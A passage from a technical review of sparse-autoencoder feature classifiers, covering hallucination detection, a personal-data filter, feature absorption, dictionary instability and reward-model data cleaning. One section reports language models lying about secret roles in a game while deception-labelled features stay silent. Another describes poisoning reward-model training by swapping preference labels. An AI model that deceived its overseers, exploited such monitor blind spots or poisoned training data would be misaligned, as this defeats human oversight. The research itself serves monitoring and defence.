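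On two collections of annotated answers and two Llama 2 models, RAGLens achieved AUCs of 0.84 to 0.90 and beat about 20 other methods in all four comparisons. Its lead over the strongest competitor ranged from 0.01 to 0.10. How well it transferred to other data depended heavily on the training set. With the smaller model, a detector trained on RAGTruth, which covers several kinds of task, scored 0.80 on a collection of summaries called AggreFact. A detector trained on AggreFact scored only 0.53 on RAGTruth, barely better than guessing.

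When RAGLens used many features, replacing them with raw activation entries made little difference. Features had an advantage when it used only a few, as in Anthropic's decision trees. This advantage is the best reason to use features in a short rule.

The explanation for one answer centres on the phrase "at the age of 34". The source document contains no age, and feature 22790, labelled "unsupported numeric/time specifics", is active on that phrase. The feature's curve rises with activation, so it moves the verdict towards "hallucination". Another feature, labelled "grounded, high-salience tokens", is active where the answer repeats "arrested" from the source, and it moves the verdict away from "hallucination". GPT-5 wrote both labels after reading 24 examples of each feature.

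Xiong and colleagues also changed feature 22790 while the model was writing, and stronger activation produced fewer invented numbers. When they raised it to 20 after "age of", the model wrote "an unspecified age", and when they set it to zero, the model wrote "25". They suggest that the feature reflects the model's awareness that it may be about to invent something. They show only two such examples for this feature, but these are enough to make its label misleading. The label describes when the feature is active, but a reader could easily conclude that the feature causes the inventions.

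Classifiers were consistently more accurate when they used each feature's value from before the encoder sets weak values to zero. On one dataset, balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, rose from 0.56 to 0.69. The classifier therefore benefits from differences among values that the encoder would set to zero. A feature's label doesn't cover these differences because it is written from texts where the feature is active.

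The explanations had some practical use. The researchers asked the model to revise 450 of its own answers, either with just the verdict or with the suspicious passages marked and explained as well. Human annotators checked 45 answers and found hallucinations in 32 of the originals, 28 of the revisions made with just the verdict, and 25 of those made with the explanations as well. Three automatic judges rated all 450, and their ratings showed smaller improvements, again with the explanations helping more than the verdict alone. The experiment didn't test marking the passages separately from naming the features, so the marking may have helped more.

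### A personal-data filter in production

The best-known deployment of a feature classifier is a filter for personal data at the Japanese internet company Rakuten. The only accounts come from the companies involved. According to Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), the filter checks messages to Rakuten's AI agents for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, calls it the first known business use of sparse autoencoders to safeguard a language model. The filter is meant to keep customers' personal data from reaching outside model providers, according to Goodfire's customer story *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*.

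A separate small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each message, and a sparse autoencoder converts the model's activations into 32,768 features. The classifier then labels every token. The companies didn't want to train on customers' data, so they trained on synthetic messages and tested on real ones. Goodfire claims that features worked considerably better than raw activations under this shift, even when the comparison included attention probes. That contradicts most of the evidence in the previous section. The company suggests several possible reasons, including its smaller dictionary, the large amount of Japanese text and the classification of single tokens rather than whole prompts.

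The company also reports an F1 of 96% for the filter, compared with 51% when it asked the same Llama model to find the personal data. It estimates that the filter costs 10 to 500 times less than larger models with similar accuracy (15 to 500 times in the customer story). Goodfire notes that raw-activation probes on the same small model would save about as much. A smaller language model fine-tuned for the task did as well as the feature classifier on exact matches and better on partial ones.

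Goodfire describes the features as very interpretable but doesn't publish any of them. The head is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. Even if every feature had a perfect name, a Rakuten engineer would have to work through many trees to find out why the filter had removed a word.

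## Where feature names fail: gaps, unstable dictionaries and random baselines

A rule such as "flag the message if it mentions an offer" works only if the offer feature activates on every kind of offer. The feature's label doesn't guarantee this, because a label can fit all the texts that activate the feature most strongly even if the feature doesn't activate on other texts the label describes.

### Feature absorption

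In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for such gaps by testing which letter a word starts with, a question with an undisputed answer. They gave small language models prompts such as "dog has the first letter:", took the activations at the word, and compared SAE features with linear probes trained to recognise each letter.

In one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, feature 6510 looks like a good detector of words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short", even though the model can spell the word and the probe classifies it correctly. Feature 1085 fires instead. It responds to variants of "short", so anyone labelling it would name it after that word.

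The model still has the information about the letter. Feature 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones.) That is about a fifth of feature 6510's similarity, but feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation vector. Switching off feature 1085 hurt the model's spelling of "short" far more than switching off any other feature. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

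The sparsity penalty rewards this. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and h the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. On the word "short", the activation vector is s + h, and a dictionary can rebuild it in two ways:

| | "Starts with S" feature | "Short" feature | Rebuilt vector | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 1, direction s | 1, direction h | s + h | 2 |
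| Absorption | 0 | 1, direction h + s | s + h | 1 |

Both versions rebuild the vector perfectly, but the penalty is proportional to the sum of activations, so absorption is cheaper. (Many autoencoders require every direction to have length 1. The "short" feature then has to fire at 1.41 to rebuild the vector, which still costs less than 2.) Chanin and colleagues prove the general case. If δ is the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1, the expected sum is

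p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the share of inputs that contain both features and p₁₀ the share that contain only the general one. The sum falls steadily as δ rises. In their toy experiment, the general feature was present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, so full absorption lowers the sum from 0.30 to 0.25. An autoencoder trained on these inputs did absorb the general feature, whereas it recovered every feature perfectly when they occurred independently.

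Training similarly favors absorption in autoencoders that limit the number of active features, because absorption lets another feature be active. The researchers found absorption in these autoencoders too.

Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general feature varied in the toy experiment, its unit sometimes fired at 0.22 instead of 1.00, and sometimes not at all. A monitor that turns activations into yes-or-no values could record both cases as "no".

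Chanin and colleagues measure absorption in real models as a fraction of the words that the probe classifies correctly. They count one of these words as absorbed if none of the letter's main features activate and one other feature aligned with the letter has by far the largest effect on the model's spelling. This measure is conservative because it misses partial absorption and cases where several features absorb the letter together. They still found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries.

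Using a related measure, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) report in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that mean absorption was between 2% and 5% for one dictionary design with 16,000 features, depending on the amount of training data. That design had more than 1,000 active features per token, so sparser dictionaries probably have higher rates.

### What a small gap does to a classifier

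Even a rate of a few percent can matter, because the missing cases aren't a random sample. In an invented example, someone trains a classifier on 1,000 dangerous prompts and 1,000 harmless ones, and 20 of the dangerous prompts are about anthrax. The feature "mentions a dangerous pathogen" fires at 2.0 on the other 980 dangerous prompts. On the anthrax prompts it doesn't fire, and an "anthrax" feature fires at 2.5 instead. Neither feature fires on harmless prompts.

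| Feature | Average, dangerous prompts | Average, harmless prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| mentions a dangerous pathogen | 1.96 | 0 | 1.96 |
| anthrax | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

If the developer keeps the 16 features with the largest differences, as in the 113-dataset study, the anthrax feature will probably not be among them. The classifier still catches 98% of dangerous prompts, and a validation set with the same mix of topics will show the same figure. But if half of next month's dangerous prompts are about anthrax, the classifier will catch only half of them.

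The explanation for a missed prompt would also be wrong. The record would show no mention of a pathogen, as with the chatty question about anthrax at the start of this report. A reviewer who checks the label against the feature's top examples will find nothing wrong, because all of them mention a pathogen.

A raw-activation probe can avoid this problem. The direction of the anthrax feature includes the pathogen direction, so the activation vector still has a pathogen component that the probe can detect. This may be one reason feature classifiers often transfer worse than probes, although none of the studies above isolated absorption as the cause. A larger feature classifier could give "anthrax" its own weight, but only if the training data contain enough anthrax prompts to learn that weight.

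Absorption therefore reduces semantic faithfulness, because the name "mentions a dangerous pathogen" covers more than the unit detects. As in the yeast example, it does not affect the classifier's causal faithfulness.

Later work has not removed the problem. Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary would not be enough. More training data doesn't reliably help either. In the design mentioned above, Ghosh and colleagues measured mean absorption of 4.1% with 5 million training tokens, 2.1% with 50 million and 5.3% with 500 million. Other researchers build a hierarchy into the dictionary so that specific features are less likely to absorb general ones. *Tree SAE* (2026) takes this approach and measures absorption with the same first-letter task. A good result on that task would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that a pathogen feature responds to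 every pathogen. A complete test of that feature needs texts about every organism the name should cover, which are harder to collect than a list of words that start with S.

Gaps can also appear when only the presentation of a request changes. Mei and Ma (2026) found in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* that a new context or format shifts the features a safety classifier uses as input. These shifts follow recurring patterns and are sometimes large enough to change the classification.

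### Different dictionaries from the same model

Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries on Llama-3-8B, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values, and about 30% of the features recurred in the second dictionary. If a dictionary lists the concepts that a model uses, the two lists should have been roughly the same.

Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens of activations, and compared each dictionary with one trained on 500 million. They paired the features of the two dictionaries one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7.

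The table shows results for two of the designs on Gemma-2-2B. The ReLU design penalises large activations, and BatchTopK keeps a fixed average number of the largest ones.

| Training tokens | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

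Most features had a recognisable partner even with little data, but far fewer had a close match. Even recognisable partners can differ in meaning. In one pair with medium similarity, the label in the small-data dictionary was about medical topics such as cancer, while the label in the large-data dictionary was about mathematical expressions and code. A highly similar pair had nearly identical labels, about comparative adjectives such as those followed by "than".

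The usual quality scores barely reflected these differences. Detecting a concept from a single feature worked about as well with 5 million tokens as with 500 million, and reconstruction was close to the reference by 25 million. Two companies could therefore build equally accurate feature classifiers for the same language model and give customers different reasons for the same decision.

The study doesn't show how much of the mismatch would disappear with enough data. Two dictionaries trained on the full 500 million tokens with different seeds might not match closely either, and Paulo and Belrose's 30% suggests they wouldn't. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that more data makes two dictionaries converge only under certain conditions, one of which is that there is a single best dictionary. If several are equally good, two training runs can produce different ones however much data they use.

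Both explanations could still be accurate. One dictionary might divide dangerous prompts by organism and another by method, and the feature names in both could all be correct. Instability therefore doesn't affect the classifier's causal faithfulness and doesn't necessarily reduce semantic faithfulness. But it weakens the claim that the listed features are the units the language model itself reasons with.

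In defense of dictionaries, Gerasimov and colleagues found in 2026 that individual features often fail to recur but the subspaces they span mostly do, and that the stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. This would explain why accuracy is stable, but it does little to help an auditor, who reads features one at a time.

### Massive activations

An auditor who concentrates on the features that matter most to the language model can't assume that they are stable. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that in many models these features are the least stable of all. The researchers ranked features by how much the model's prediction error rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no match in a dictionary trained with another seed, compared with about 27 of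 50 features chosen at random.

The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector at certain tokens, often the first. They help the model direct its attention and can be mostly independent of the text's content. In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variation in the activation vectors, and an autoencoder can rebuild that direction in many ways. Suppose it is (1, 0, 0). Two runs might rebuild it like this:

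run 1: 0.833 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 0.833 × (0.6, −0.8, 0) = (1, 0, 0)

run 2: 0.833 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + 0.833 × (0.6, 0, −0.8) = (1, 0, 0)

The two runs give equally good results with different features, whose cosine similarity is 0.36. If the first feature in run 1 is deleted, only the second feature's contribution remains, (0.5, −0.67, 0). The −0.67 no longer cancels, so the deletion adds an error in a direction where the original vector had no component. The model's predictions get worse, and the deleted feature looks important. Delisle and Tan confirmed this in four models, where the part of the features outside the dominant direction accounted for 88% to 100% of the damage.

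Massive activations also make reconstruction look better than it is. The dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction, where most of the information about the text would be.

As a remedy, Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant direction from the activations, train the autoencoder on the rest, and add the direction back after reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For existing dictionaries, leaving out the 1–4% of features that partly align with the direction worked nearly as well. But across the whole dictionary, the share of features with a match stayed between 44% and 68%, so most of the instability has other causes.

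A penalty on the size of activations also helps. In the example above, two features need a total activation of 1.67, while a single feature pointing in the right direction needs only 1. On GPT-2, adding this penalty raised the share of matched top-50 features from 6.4% to 94.9%. But the same kind of penalty rewards absorption in Chanin and colleagues' proof, so it might make absorption worse.

The bypass had little effect on feature classifiers. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on four tasks (two on sentiment, one on news topics and one on emotions), each using the 20 features most informative about the label. With the bypass, accuracy averaged over the four tasks changed by less than one percentage point in every model. Changes on single tasks ranged from a loss of 2.44 points to a gain of 3.13. The small average effect makes sense if the features that rebuild the dominant direction carry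 little information about a text's topic or sentiment, because they would then rarely be among the 20.

The Gemma 2 models, which many experiments in this report used, are the least affected. Their most important features usually recurred even without the bypass, so massive activations are unlikely to explain why feature classifiers did poorly on the 113 datasets.

Massive activations mainly undermine causal claims about the language model. Deleting a feature may have a large effect because it breaks a cancellation, and such an effect doesn't show that the model uses the concept in the feature's name. Massive activations can also make the names less accurate. On Pythia-1.4B, labels for the most important features predicted activations much better after the bypass, with the AUC rising from 0.55 to 0.73 in one test.

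### Partly random dictionaries

Researchers usually defend a dictionary by pointing to its test scores. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how well a dictionary could score if training couldn't learn an essential part of it. They built three kinds:

- In the frozen decoder, the feature directions are random and never change. Training adjusts only the encoder, which decides when each feature fires.
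- In the frozen encoder, the weights that decide when a feature fires are random. Training adjusts only the firing threshold and the directions.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. The encoder trains normally.

They compared these with a normally trained dictionary of 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B. The probing tests measure how accurately the best one or five features identify a concept such as a profession or a programming language, where guessing gives 0.5. The editing test replaces some feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still says people there speak French.

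| Dictionary (BatchTopK, layer 12) | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The labels also fit the partly random features surprisingly well. A language model that used the labels to predict which texts would activate a feature was right 88% of the time for the soft-frozen decoder and 90% for the trained dictionary. With the frozen encoder, its predictions were still right more than 70% of the time for about 30% of features.

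Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that their baselines match trained dictionaries, because they compare the trained dictionary with whichever baseline did best on each test. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing but does badly on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does well on editing but worse on probing. Across all models and layers, the trained dictionary was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

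The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in a space of this size usually have a similarity of about 0.02, so a decoder direction can still learn a lot under this constraint.

The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for feature classifiers because they use only the activations the encoder computes, and the other two baselines have trained encoders. Training added 8 points over this baseline with one feature and 12 points with five. The trained features therefore contain something useful, but the 0.64 score from random weights is a reason for caution, because with 73,728 features to choose from, one will match almost any concept fairly well by chance.

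One objection to the experiment is that testing features one at a time is unfair because they may carry meaning as groups. Korznikov and colleagues reply that with five features the trained dictionary was still only 3% to 8% better than the best baseline. Those percentages understate the difference. At layer 19, accuracy was 0.900 for the trained dictionary and 0.829 for the best baseline, so the error rates were about 10% and 17%. The objection therefore has some force, but accepting it means giving up the main attraction of a readable classifier, which is that each name is supposed to explain something on its own.

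The researchers also ran a test where they knew the right answer. They created 3,200 artificial features, mixed them into vectors with 100 entries and trained four kinds of autoencoder on the result. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones. For a safety classifier this is a bad pattern, because the concepts it needs, such as a particular method of producing a toxin, are rare in ordinary text. (The artificial features occurred independently of each other, which real concepts don't.)

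Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not of sparse autoencoders themselves. That seems right. If a frozen-encoder feature's label predicts its activations, the feature is semantically faithful, at least on the tested texts, and a classifier that uses it does depend on it. The results undermine the inference that a feature with good scores corresponds to a concept in the language model. Madsen and colleagues make the same criticism when they argue for training concepts into a model. In their view, a sparse feature can help rebuild an activation without being a causal unit of the model's computation.

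### Features labelled "deception"

This step matters most when a label seems to describe what the model is doing. In *The Secret Agenda*, a 2025 study, DeLeeuw and colleagues had 38 language models play a game where a player can gain by lying about its secret role. Models from every family lied when it helped them win. In models with public dictionaries, the researchers then tested whether features automatically labeled as being about deception responded to the lies.

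These features rarely activated while the models were lying. Steering the models with more than 100 features related to deception also failed to prevent the lies.

This is probably because these labels, like Steerling-8B's, describe texts rather than the model's intentions. A player who falsely claims to be on the honest team may write the same sentence an honest player would, with no mention of deception. Deception features in Anthropic's transcript review had the opposite problem and produced false alarms.

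The dictionaries may still contain traces of lying that the search missed, because it started from the labels. In a second scenario, about insider trading, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels and plotted all the feature activations together. Deceptive and compliant responses formed different patterns, but the responses also differ in content, so the patterns may reflect subject matter rather than deception. The failure to steer is also ambiguous, because a feature can track lying without controlling it. One game can't establish that deception labels always fail. In Anthropic's review, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while a model looked for its grading criteria.

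This failure reduces the semantic faithfulness of feature names. An operator who reads "deception: 0" will take it as evidence of honesty, but it may only mean that the text isn't about deceit.

### Do trained concept layers have the same faults?

CB-LLM and Steerling-8B fix the names before training, which protects their named units from some of these problems. In Steerling, no sparsity penalty pushes the "dangerous pathogen" unit toward zero whenever an "anthrax" unit is active. The labels can create the same gap, though, if the annotator tags passages with "anthrax" and omits the broader concept. CB-LLM's correction step creates a similar gap for "amazing flavors" in negative reviews. Developers can at least search the labels for such gaps, whereas a sparse autoencoder has no labels to search.

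Trained units should also be more stable in meaning. If Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B again from another seed, unit 20,000 would have the same name and learn from the same labels. Its concept leakage and its share of each prediction could still change, because the labels don't determine them. The model's unknown units have no preset names or labels, so they may well differ from run to run.

Random baselines are also a problem for trained layers if the only evidence is accuracy on the final task. As the earlier example with lists of random nouns showed, CB-LLM's correction would let a classifier succeed with meaningless concepts. But researchers can test trained layers better by comparing each unit with held-out labels for its own concept, as Guide Labs did. The labels may be faulty, but this test doesn't involve picking the best of 73,728 candidates after seeing the results.

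Massive activations are probably less of a concern for Steerling, because its concept layer comes just before the output. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found that the dominant direction accounted for over 90% of the variation in an early layer and a middle layer but only 11% in the last layer, where the most important features were stable. Steerling-8B is a different kind of model, so someone would have to check whether the same holds there. Its known and unknown parts can still cancel each other out, as described earlier.

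Training a concept layer on labels that describe texts does not solve the problem with "deception". To detect lies, the layer would need examples in which the model internally represented the truth but output something else, and someone would have to identify those examples.

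## Repairing classifiers and reward models by their features

A feature name that is only partly right may still tell an engineer what to remove. Suppose a classifier that screens job applications ranks men above equally qualified women. An engineer finds a feature labelled "women's sports" with a large negative weight and deletes it, and most of the gap disappears. The label may still be wrong. If the feature also responded to women's first names, the classifier was penalising women in general, and an engineer who trusts the label will wrongly tell applicants that they were marked down for mentioning a women's sport.

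Editing a correctly named feature can still fail because other units can carry the same information, as "Excessive fees" did after Sun and colleagues removed "overpriced" from CB-LLM. An edit can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the feature's activation. For example, suppressing a concept in Steerling-8B also makes the words associated with it less likely.

Testing a model on new data before and after an edit is enough to show that the edit worked. To show that it worked because of the feature names, researchers need to compare it with alternatives, such as removing the same number of random features, removing a single direction taken from an ordinary probe, or retraining the model on better data. If one of these works just as well, the feature names added little.

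### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In his reply to the DeepMind notes, Marks asked for a test in which a person chooses features by name. He had already tried one a year earlier in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SHIFT. In SHIFT, a person examines the features behind a classifier's decisions and removes those that shouldn't matter.

The researchers trained a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Its inputs were activations from Pythia-70M, a very small open language model, averaged over all tokens. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could get a perfect score by detecting gender alone. The researchers then tested it on biographies from the same collection, Bias in Bios, with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and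 female nurses.

The classifier got the profession right in 61.9% of cases, and its answer matched the person's gender (professor for men, nurse for women) in 87.4%. The four groups are the same size, so it must have been right for about 99% of the male professors and female nurses but only about 25% of the female professors and male nurses.

To find out which features mattered, the researchers trained dictionaries for the token embeddings and for three components of each of the model's six layers, more than 600,000 features in all. For each feature they estimated its effect on the training biographies:

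effect = error with the feature set to zero − normal error

Sixty-seven features had a large enough effect to be listed. The researchers looked at the texts that activated each one most strongly and at the words it made more likely, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. One of the 55 responds to words about women in biographies of women and makes "husband" and "née" more likely. Among those they kept is a feature that responds to "RN" and "nurse". They set the 55 features to zero whenever the model ran. In an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the same biased biographies.

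| Classifier | Profession correct | Matches gender (ideal: 50%) | Profession correct, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Similarity to 20 keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Oracle, trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

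The edit clearly worked. After retraining, the classifier came close to the oracle, although SHIFT used no labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors. Retraining was also a hard test of whether the edit had removed gender information, because gender still predicted every label in the training data and the classifier could have relearned to use any clear trace of it. Instead, its answers matched gender even less often than before retraining.

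A faint trace may remain in the reconstruction errors, some of which also affected the classifier. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) later mapped a classifier for the same task using a more specialised dictionary, but the map still contains influential, unnamed error terms.

Marks and colleagues could not repeat the procedure with neurons, which are single entries of the model's internal vectors, because they couldn't tell what the neurons meant. Human raters gave the features for this task an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, and the neurons 36.0. The researchers instead used the balanced data to find and remove the 55 neurons that contributed most to detecting gender. The balanced data gave this method an unfair advantage, but accuracy still reached only 75.5%. This is good evidence that features are better units to edit than neurons.

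The keyword classifier in the table is a small concept bottleneck. Its 20 units measure how similar a biography is to words such as "hospital", "tenure" and "nurse". None of the words refers to gender, but the classifier's answers still matched gender 60.1% of the time. This looks like concept leakage, since the model's vector for "nurse" may well include an association with women.

Did reading the features guide the repair? One comparison suggests that it did. The researchers also removed the 55 listed features that contributed most to detecting gender on the balanced data, and profession accuracy was again 88.5%. A person reading features therefore chose about as well as someone who had the missing labels. (The published worst-group accuracy for this comparison is 62.9%, which can't be right if the groups are equally large, because the other two figures imply at least 68%.)

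The researchers did not report a comparison with random removal, which would be useful because they removed so much of the list. Removing 55 of the 67 features at random would eliminate about 45 of the same features and ten of the twelve that the researchers kept. Accuracy would probably fall, but without that result it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from reading the features.

### Deleting the words instead

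A biography reveals gender mostly through particular words, such as "she" or a first name. The forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that this makes the task too simple to validate SHIFT, because anyone who knows about the problem can delete those words.

In the post's test, a classifier trained on the biased biographies with gender-related words removed reached 92.7% on unbiased data, compared with 89% for one trained on unbiased data with those words left in. Both classifiers used only embeddings, the vectors that represent single tokens before a language model takes their context into account. The 92.7% comes from one random seed and a model other than Pythia, and Pythia's embeddings worked less well.

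SHIFT's edit still worked, and the names of its gender features were probably right, because it is easy to check whether a feature responds to "she". But gender features are among the easiest to name, so the experiment is weak evidence that a person could repair a classifier that relies on something no list of words covers, such as a manipulative tone.

Deleting words requires someone to suspect gender first, whereas a person who had never thought of it would notice it in the list of 67 features. Marks and colleagues present this as a main benefit of SHIFT, but they built the biased dataset themselves, so they knew what they were looking for. A better test would give the features to someone who hasn't been told what is wrong with the data.

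### Searching for a classifier's mistakes

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for this kind of search. The paper's example is a classifier that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. Its dictionary has 6,144 features, eight of which can be active at each token.

For each feature, SAEfarer collects the articles in which the feature activates on at least one token and compares the predicted topics with the true ones. A user can then rank the features by a particular mistake, such as science articles that the classifier took for business:

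share = (activating articles with true topic "science" and prediction "business") / (all activating articles)

If a feature for game consoles activated in 80 articles, and the classifier wrongly filed 24 of them under business, the feature's share would be 30%. The user can read the passages that activate the feature and type in new sentences to see whether they activate it too.

The ranking counts every activation equally, however weak. One feature responds strongly to the Space Shuttle but also activates weakly on "shuttled" in an article unrelated to space. The ranking can also mislead when a feature activates in only a few articles. Suppose the classifier gets 10% of articles wrong and 1,000 features activate in only five articles each. By chance alone, about nine of those features would have an error rate of 60% or more. SAEfarer shows how often each feature activates, so users can discount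 the rare ones.

There is little evidence from users. Five PhD students who already knew about sparse autoencoders explored the news classifier for half an hour each. They rated the tool 79 out of 100 on average on a standard usability questionnaire, which counts as "good", and found the rankings helpful. Some complained about features that they couldn't interpret or whose behaviour they couldn't reproduce with their own sentences. Others suspected that some of the classifier's "errors" were mistakes in the labels, but the snippets on the screen were too short for them to check.

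Kerrigan and colleagues didn't count how many real faults the students found, and nobody tried to repair the classifier. Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings show correlation, not cause. For example, articles about game consoles might be hard to classify because they are about both technology and sales. In that case, deleting the console feature would remove a useful clue without fixing anything.

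### Why the criteria of a reward model matter

Developers use reward models to teach language models which answers people prefer. People first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model is usually a language model with a head that outputs a single score, r, and it learns from these choices by minimising

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the chosen answer scores 1.6 and the rejected one 0.6, the reward model gives the human choice a probability of σ(1.6 − 0.6), or 73%. Developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores.

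Training pushes a language model towards whatever raises the reward model's score, so a fault in the score can change how the language model behaves. If people happened to choose the longer answer in most training pairs, the reward model may have learned to reward length, and the language model will learn to pad its answers. A hidden cue therefore does more harm in a reward model than in an ordinary classifier, where it causes some wrong classifications. A developer who sees only the score can't tell whether an answer scored well because it was accurate or because it was padded.

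### Sorting preference data by safety features

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, use features to find the training pairs that teach a reward model about safety. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs, and then trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on a reward model's activations. For each feature they added up its activations at the ends of sentences, once over all chosen answers (h⁺) and once over all rejected ones (h⁻), and calculated

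s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, and it keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. With C = 500, a feature with totals of 800 and 200 gets a score of 0.4. A feature with totals of 4 and 0 gets only 0.008, although it never activated on a rejected answer.

GPT-4o then read examples for the features with the largest positive or negative scores and rated each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. On 500 random features, its ratings matched people's more than 80% of the time. The researchers kept 32 features rated 5. To score an answer, they added the activations of the features with positive s, subtracted those of the features with negative s, and divided by the answer's length. A pair's score is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's, so a high value means the chosen answer is much safer by this measure.

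In the poisoning experiment, they swapped the labels "chosen" and "rejected" in the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models on the altered data. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a public collection of answer pairs, with 5% of the training pairs swapped.

| Pairs swapped | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 89.4% | 94.9% | 89.1% |
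| Random | 92.8% | 84.1% | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| Ranked by the gap in reward | 77.7% | 57.5% | 81.1% | 54.5% |
| Ranked by safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% | 75.1% | 90.5% |

Swapping pairs ranked by safety features lowered safety accuracy the most and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary chat. Swapping only 0.5% of the pairs, about 500, lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy from 92.3% to 83.1%. Shi and colleagues also ranked the pairs using scores from GPT-4o-mini, but swapping 5% by that ranking left the smaller model's safety accuracy at 91.9% and lowered its chat accuracy to 76.8%. The features were therefore far better at finding the pairs that matter for safety.

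The repair, which the researchers call denoising, had a smaller effect. They removed the pairs with the lowest scores, in which the chosen answer was barely safer than the rejected one, or less safe. Removing 4% of the pairs raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the larger one. Removing random pairs gave the smaller model between 91.2% and 93.0%, depending on how many they removed, so the gain is modest but probably not due to chance. When they used a dictionary that they had not fine-tuned on safety data, removing 4% of the pairs lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy to 90.3%.

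These edits to the data worked, but the feature names played only a limited part. GPT-4o decides only whether a feature concerns safety. The sign of s, which comes from the human choices, determines whether the feature counts for or against an answer, and it can contradict the feature's description.

Setting the signs from the descriptions would have given at least two features the wrong sign. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as capturing content that promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, but its s is +0.59, so it is more active in the chosen answers, perhaps because refusals often mention what they refuse. GPT-4o and a human annotator both described another feature as being about avoiding harm, but it counts against safety. In one of its examples, the chosen answer explains how to backstab an enemy in the video game *Dark Souls* and the rejected answer refuses to.

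The study's controls vary how the pairs are chosen, but not how the features are chosen. To isolate the effect of the descriptions, the researchers could have repeated the experiment with 32 random features, or with the 32 highest-scoring features and no rating by GPT-4o. They also didn't rank the pairs with an ordinary safety probe on the raw activations. Such probes did well in DeepMind's test, so one might have found the same pairs.

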